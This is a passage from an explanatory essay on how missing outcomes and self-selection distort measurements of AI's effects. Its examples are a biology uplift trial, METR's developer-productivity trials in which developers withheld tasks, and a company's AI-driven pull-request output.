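Twenty-five people in the trial have missing outcomes because they left early or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counts them as not completing. This is like labelling every rejected applicant bad, but it matters less here because the dropouts were split almost evenly, 13 with AI and 12 without. If all 25 had finished, the completion rate would have been about 22% in both groups.

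As a stand-in for what refusals hide, the trial covers one part of the problem. The harm a refusal prevents can be written as

the chance that the asker would try to cause harm × (chance of success with the answer − chance of success without it) × the damage done.

Hong and colleagues estimated the term in brackets for novices. They recruited and paid volunteers, so the trial doesn't measure how many people who ask about viruses have bad intentions. It also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, simplified the DNA work, and kept the tasks separate. A real attempt would face all of these difficulties, and someone with training might benefit more from the same answers than a novice.

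The bracketed term also changes with every new model. At the start, participants had Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 series, and OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.5, among others. GPT-5 arrived on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, too late to help much with work that takes weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate. They add that newer models built for biology make fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the weaknesses they recorded.

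By September 2026, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. This is consistent with the trial, which tested models more than a year older on people with less training. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the models from summer 2025, so a developer that used it to justify a looser filter on a 2026 model would be relying on outcomes from different models.

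## Coding assistants and the work developers will not do without them

The biology trial had a comparison group because 76 people agreed to do laboratory work without AI. To measure what a coding assistant adds, researchers also need programmers to do similar work without one. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, ran such a trial with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. When it began a second trial that August, more of the programmers it approached were unwilling to do half their work without AI.

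### A coin flip for each task

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited developers who had worked for an average of five years on large open-source projects, whose code is public. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then flipped a simulated coin for each task to decide whether the developer could use AI on it. The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with it disallowed. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

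Every task has two possible completion times, one with AI and one without, and the researchers see only one. A coin flip determines which, so the unseen times are missing at random by design, like the outcomes of the payments that Stripe blocked. Fixing the task before the flip also matters, because developers with an assistant may write longer code or split one job into several, which would inflate a count of lines or finished jobs.

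Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economists and machine learning experts had forecast reductions of 39% and 38%.

The slowdown was measured with the tools of February to June 2025, mainly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and among developers who knew their projects very well. By early 2026 METR thought it likely that AI was speeding developers up more than it had then. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured still matters, because the second trial depended on what developers believed AI would do for them.

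### What went missing from the second trial

The second trial covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial. METR cut the pay to $50 an hour.

| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

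Both of the later intervals include zero effect. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2026) call the new data an unreliable signal, mostly because of which developers and tasks were missing from the trial. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR (2026) that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

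The 30% to 50% figure is a share of developers, not of tasks. METR thinks a minority of tasks and a minority of developers are missing, but it gives no count of either.

Some outcomes also went missing after the coin flip. Some developers were less likely to finish a task assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers abandon the longest tasks, work without AI will seem faster than it is, and the study will understate AI's benefit. Other developers found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

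The tasks developers withheld are like a lender's rejected applicants. METR's records cover only tasks that developers were willing to do without AI, so they understate how useful AI is across all the developers' work. The outcomes are missing not at random, because developers withheld tasks based on the benefit the trial was meant to measure. A lender at least has the rejected applicants' files, whereas METR has no record of the withheld tasks.

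### How a fair coin gives the wrong answer

Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take 10 hours by hand, and holds back the 20 on which AI helps most.

| Effect of AI | Tasks | Hours each by hand | Hours each with AI | Submitted to the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 40 | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Some help | 40 | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Does most of the work | 20 | 10 | 2 | No |

All 100 tasks would take 1,000 hours by hand and 760 with AI, a saving of 24%. The 80 submitted tasks would take 800 hours by hand and 720 with AI, a saving of 10%. The coin flip lets the trial correctly estimate the saving on the submitted tasks, but adding developers who choose their tasks in the same way would not bring the estimate closer to 24%.

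The error can hide the benefit completely. If AI slowed the first 40 tasks to 12 hours each, the submitted tasks would take 800 hours with or without AI. The trial would then show no gain, even though AI would still save 16% of the time across all 100 tasks.

METR says that its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true gain for these developers. This holds only if they held back tasks on which AI saves more time than usual. In the first trial, their forecasts of how long tasks would take had correlations of 0.59 to 0.64 with the actual times, but they were wrong about whether AI would help on average. They may still know which tasks it helps most. But some may hold back a task because it is tedious by hand, and AI may make tedious work easier without making it faster. If the 20 withheld tasks would have taken 11 hours each with AI, the true saving would be 6%, rather than the 10% found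 in the trial.

### A company that told everyone to use AI

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company asked its engineers to double their output within a year by adopting AI. The company measured output as the number of *pull requests*, or bundles of code changes submitted for review, that each engineer got merged per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from a baseline of 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, slightly more than double. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

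Everyone got the target on the same day, so there is no comparison group for estimating what would have happened in April 2026 without it. A court that let one model decide every case would also have no comparison group. He and colleagues had a partial comparison for the tools themselves, because developers started using them at different times. Of the 564 developers with at least three active months, 113 never appeared in the tool logs.

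Those 113 are a poor proxy for everyone else. Thirty-six had submitted pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written, so they were probably using tools the logs didn't cover. Some of the others may have left before the tools were widely available. Early adopters produced more pull requests even before they had the tools, so the researchers compared each person with their own earlier output.

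The estimated effect of adopting an AI tool on a developer's monthly pull requests depends on the adjustment for general trends. The estimate was a 42% increase in the simplest model, and 22% after removing every change the whole company shared in a given month. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted gave 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. Removing shared changes guards against crediting AI with a busy quarter, but it also removes any gain AI brought to everyone at once.

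These percentages are averages for the period after adoption, and the gain appeared to grow with use. He and colleagues' preferred estimate, which includes that growth, is a gain of 1.46 times for a given developer at April 2026 usage, well below 2.09. They warn that productive people accumulate AI use faster, so part of the growth may reflect who the heavy users are.

He and colleagues call their results an "upper envelope" in the first version of the paper and an "upper bound" in a revision. They mean that other companies should expect smaller effects, since the one they studied was enthusiastic about AI, set no limit on tool budgets and had many new code repositories. They aren't giving a worst-case bound on AI's effect at the company itself, which could be higher or lower than 1.46.

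The number of pull requests also measures work done less precisely than time on a fixed task does, especially when that number is a target. The researchers found no sign that people were splitting work to raise the count, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But longer code does not necessarily mean more work was done, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%.

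### Bounds and better pay

METR's February post lists changes the group was considering, including shorter, more intensive trials with possibly higher pay, tasks set by the researchers, and random assignment by developer instead of by task. If the researchers set the tasks, developers could not hold back the ones AI helps most, but they could still decline to join. This change would also bring back the artificial exercises that the 2025 trial was designed to avoid.

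Another option was to use better questionnaires. In May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while three questions about the value of the work gave medians of 1.4 to 2 times. METR doubts that the gains are this large, given how much developers overestimated AI's benefits in 2025. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the survey has its own selection problem.

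If developers logged every task they planned to do, including those they held back, researchers could calculate bounds on the time AI saves. In the example, the 20 withheld tasks make up a fifth of the hours by hand. If AI helps on them at least as much as on the others, the overall saving is at least 10%. It is at most 28%, which it would reach only if the withheld tasks took no time with AI. The true saving of 24% is inside that range. For METR's new developers, whose measured saving was 4%, the same assumptions and an invented withheld share of one fifth would give a range of 4% to 23%, before allowing for chance. Without assuming that AI helps at least as much on the withheld tasks, there is no lower limit, because AI could slow a task by any amount, whereas a rejected applicant can do no worse than default.

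Higher pay would bring some of the missing tasks back. A developer who values an hour at $100 would give up $900 worth of time on average by submitting the task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without, because there is an even chance of having to spend the 18 extra hours. METR would pay for 11 hours on average, which comes to $1,650 at the first trial's rate of $150 an hour and $550 at the second's rate of $50. The developer would therefore submit the task at the first rate but not the second, and would break even at about $82 an hour. A task on which AI saves no time takes no extra hours, so it is worth submitting at either rate. METR believes that higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the missing tasks, but that the pay cut probably contributed.

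Developers want more money to work without AI tools as the tools improve, because they lose more hours without them. In the May survey, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the question was hypothetical and partly because Claude Opus 4.6 estimated the salaries. It suggests repeating the question and then actually taking away some respondents' access for a month. That would make people answer more carefully, and it could let researchers observe a month of work without AI from people who would never volunteer for a trial.

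### Random rollouts and earlier periods

METR acknowledges that randomly assigning each developer to work with or without AI would make people who are unwilling to work without it even less likely to join, and would make the trial less reliable at detecting effects. An employer could prevent developers from opting out or holding back tasks by randomly choosing which teams get a tool first and using the teams still waiting as the comparison group.

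Without such a draw, researchers have to use the dates that firms chose. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. They found that both raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry through to software output. With agents, code review became the bottleneck. Firms that adopted early may differ from those that waited, a problem that a random draw would avoid.

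Timing is also a problem for a random rollout. At the company that He and colleagues studied, a developer's output took nine months with the tools to roughly double, so some teams would have to wait most of a year for them. Perhaps few software firms still have teams without AI. A firm with no such teams could randomise an upgrade, but it would learn only how much better the new assistant is than the old one.

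Comparing output across time periods doesn't require anyone to give up AI, but it can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed. He and colleagues tried to tie the rise in output to the release of particular models. As a check, they added a fake release in August 2025, when no new model came out, and output appeared to jump as much as it did for the real releases.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reports that METR has since studied Anthropic by comparing periods (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones). METR estimated that capabilities had advanced since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also judged that AI's own contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration. The range applies to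 the size of the acceleration, and AI's share of it is a separate judgement because nobody has observed Anthropic doing the same research over the same months without its models.
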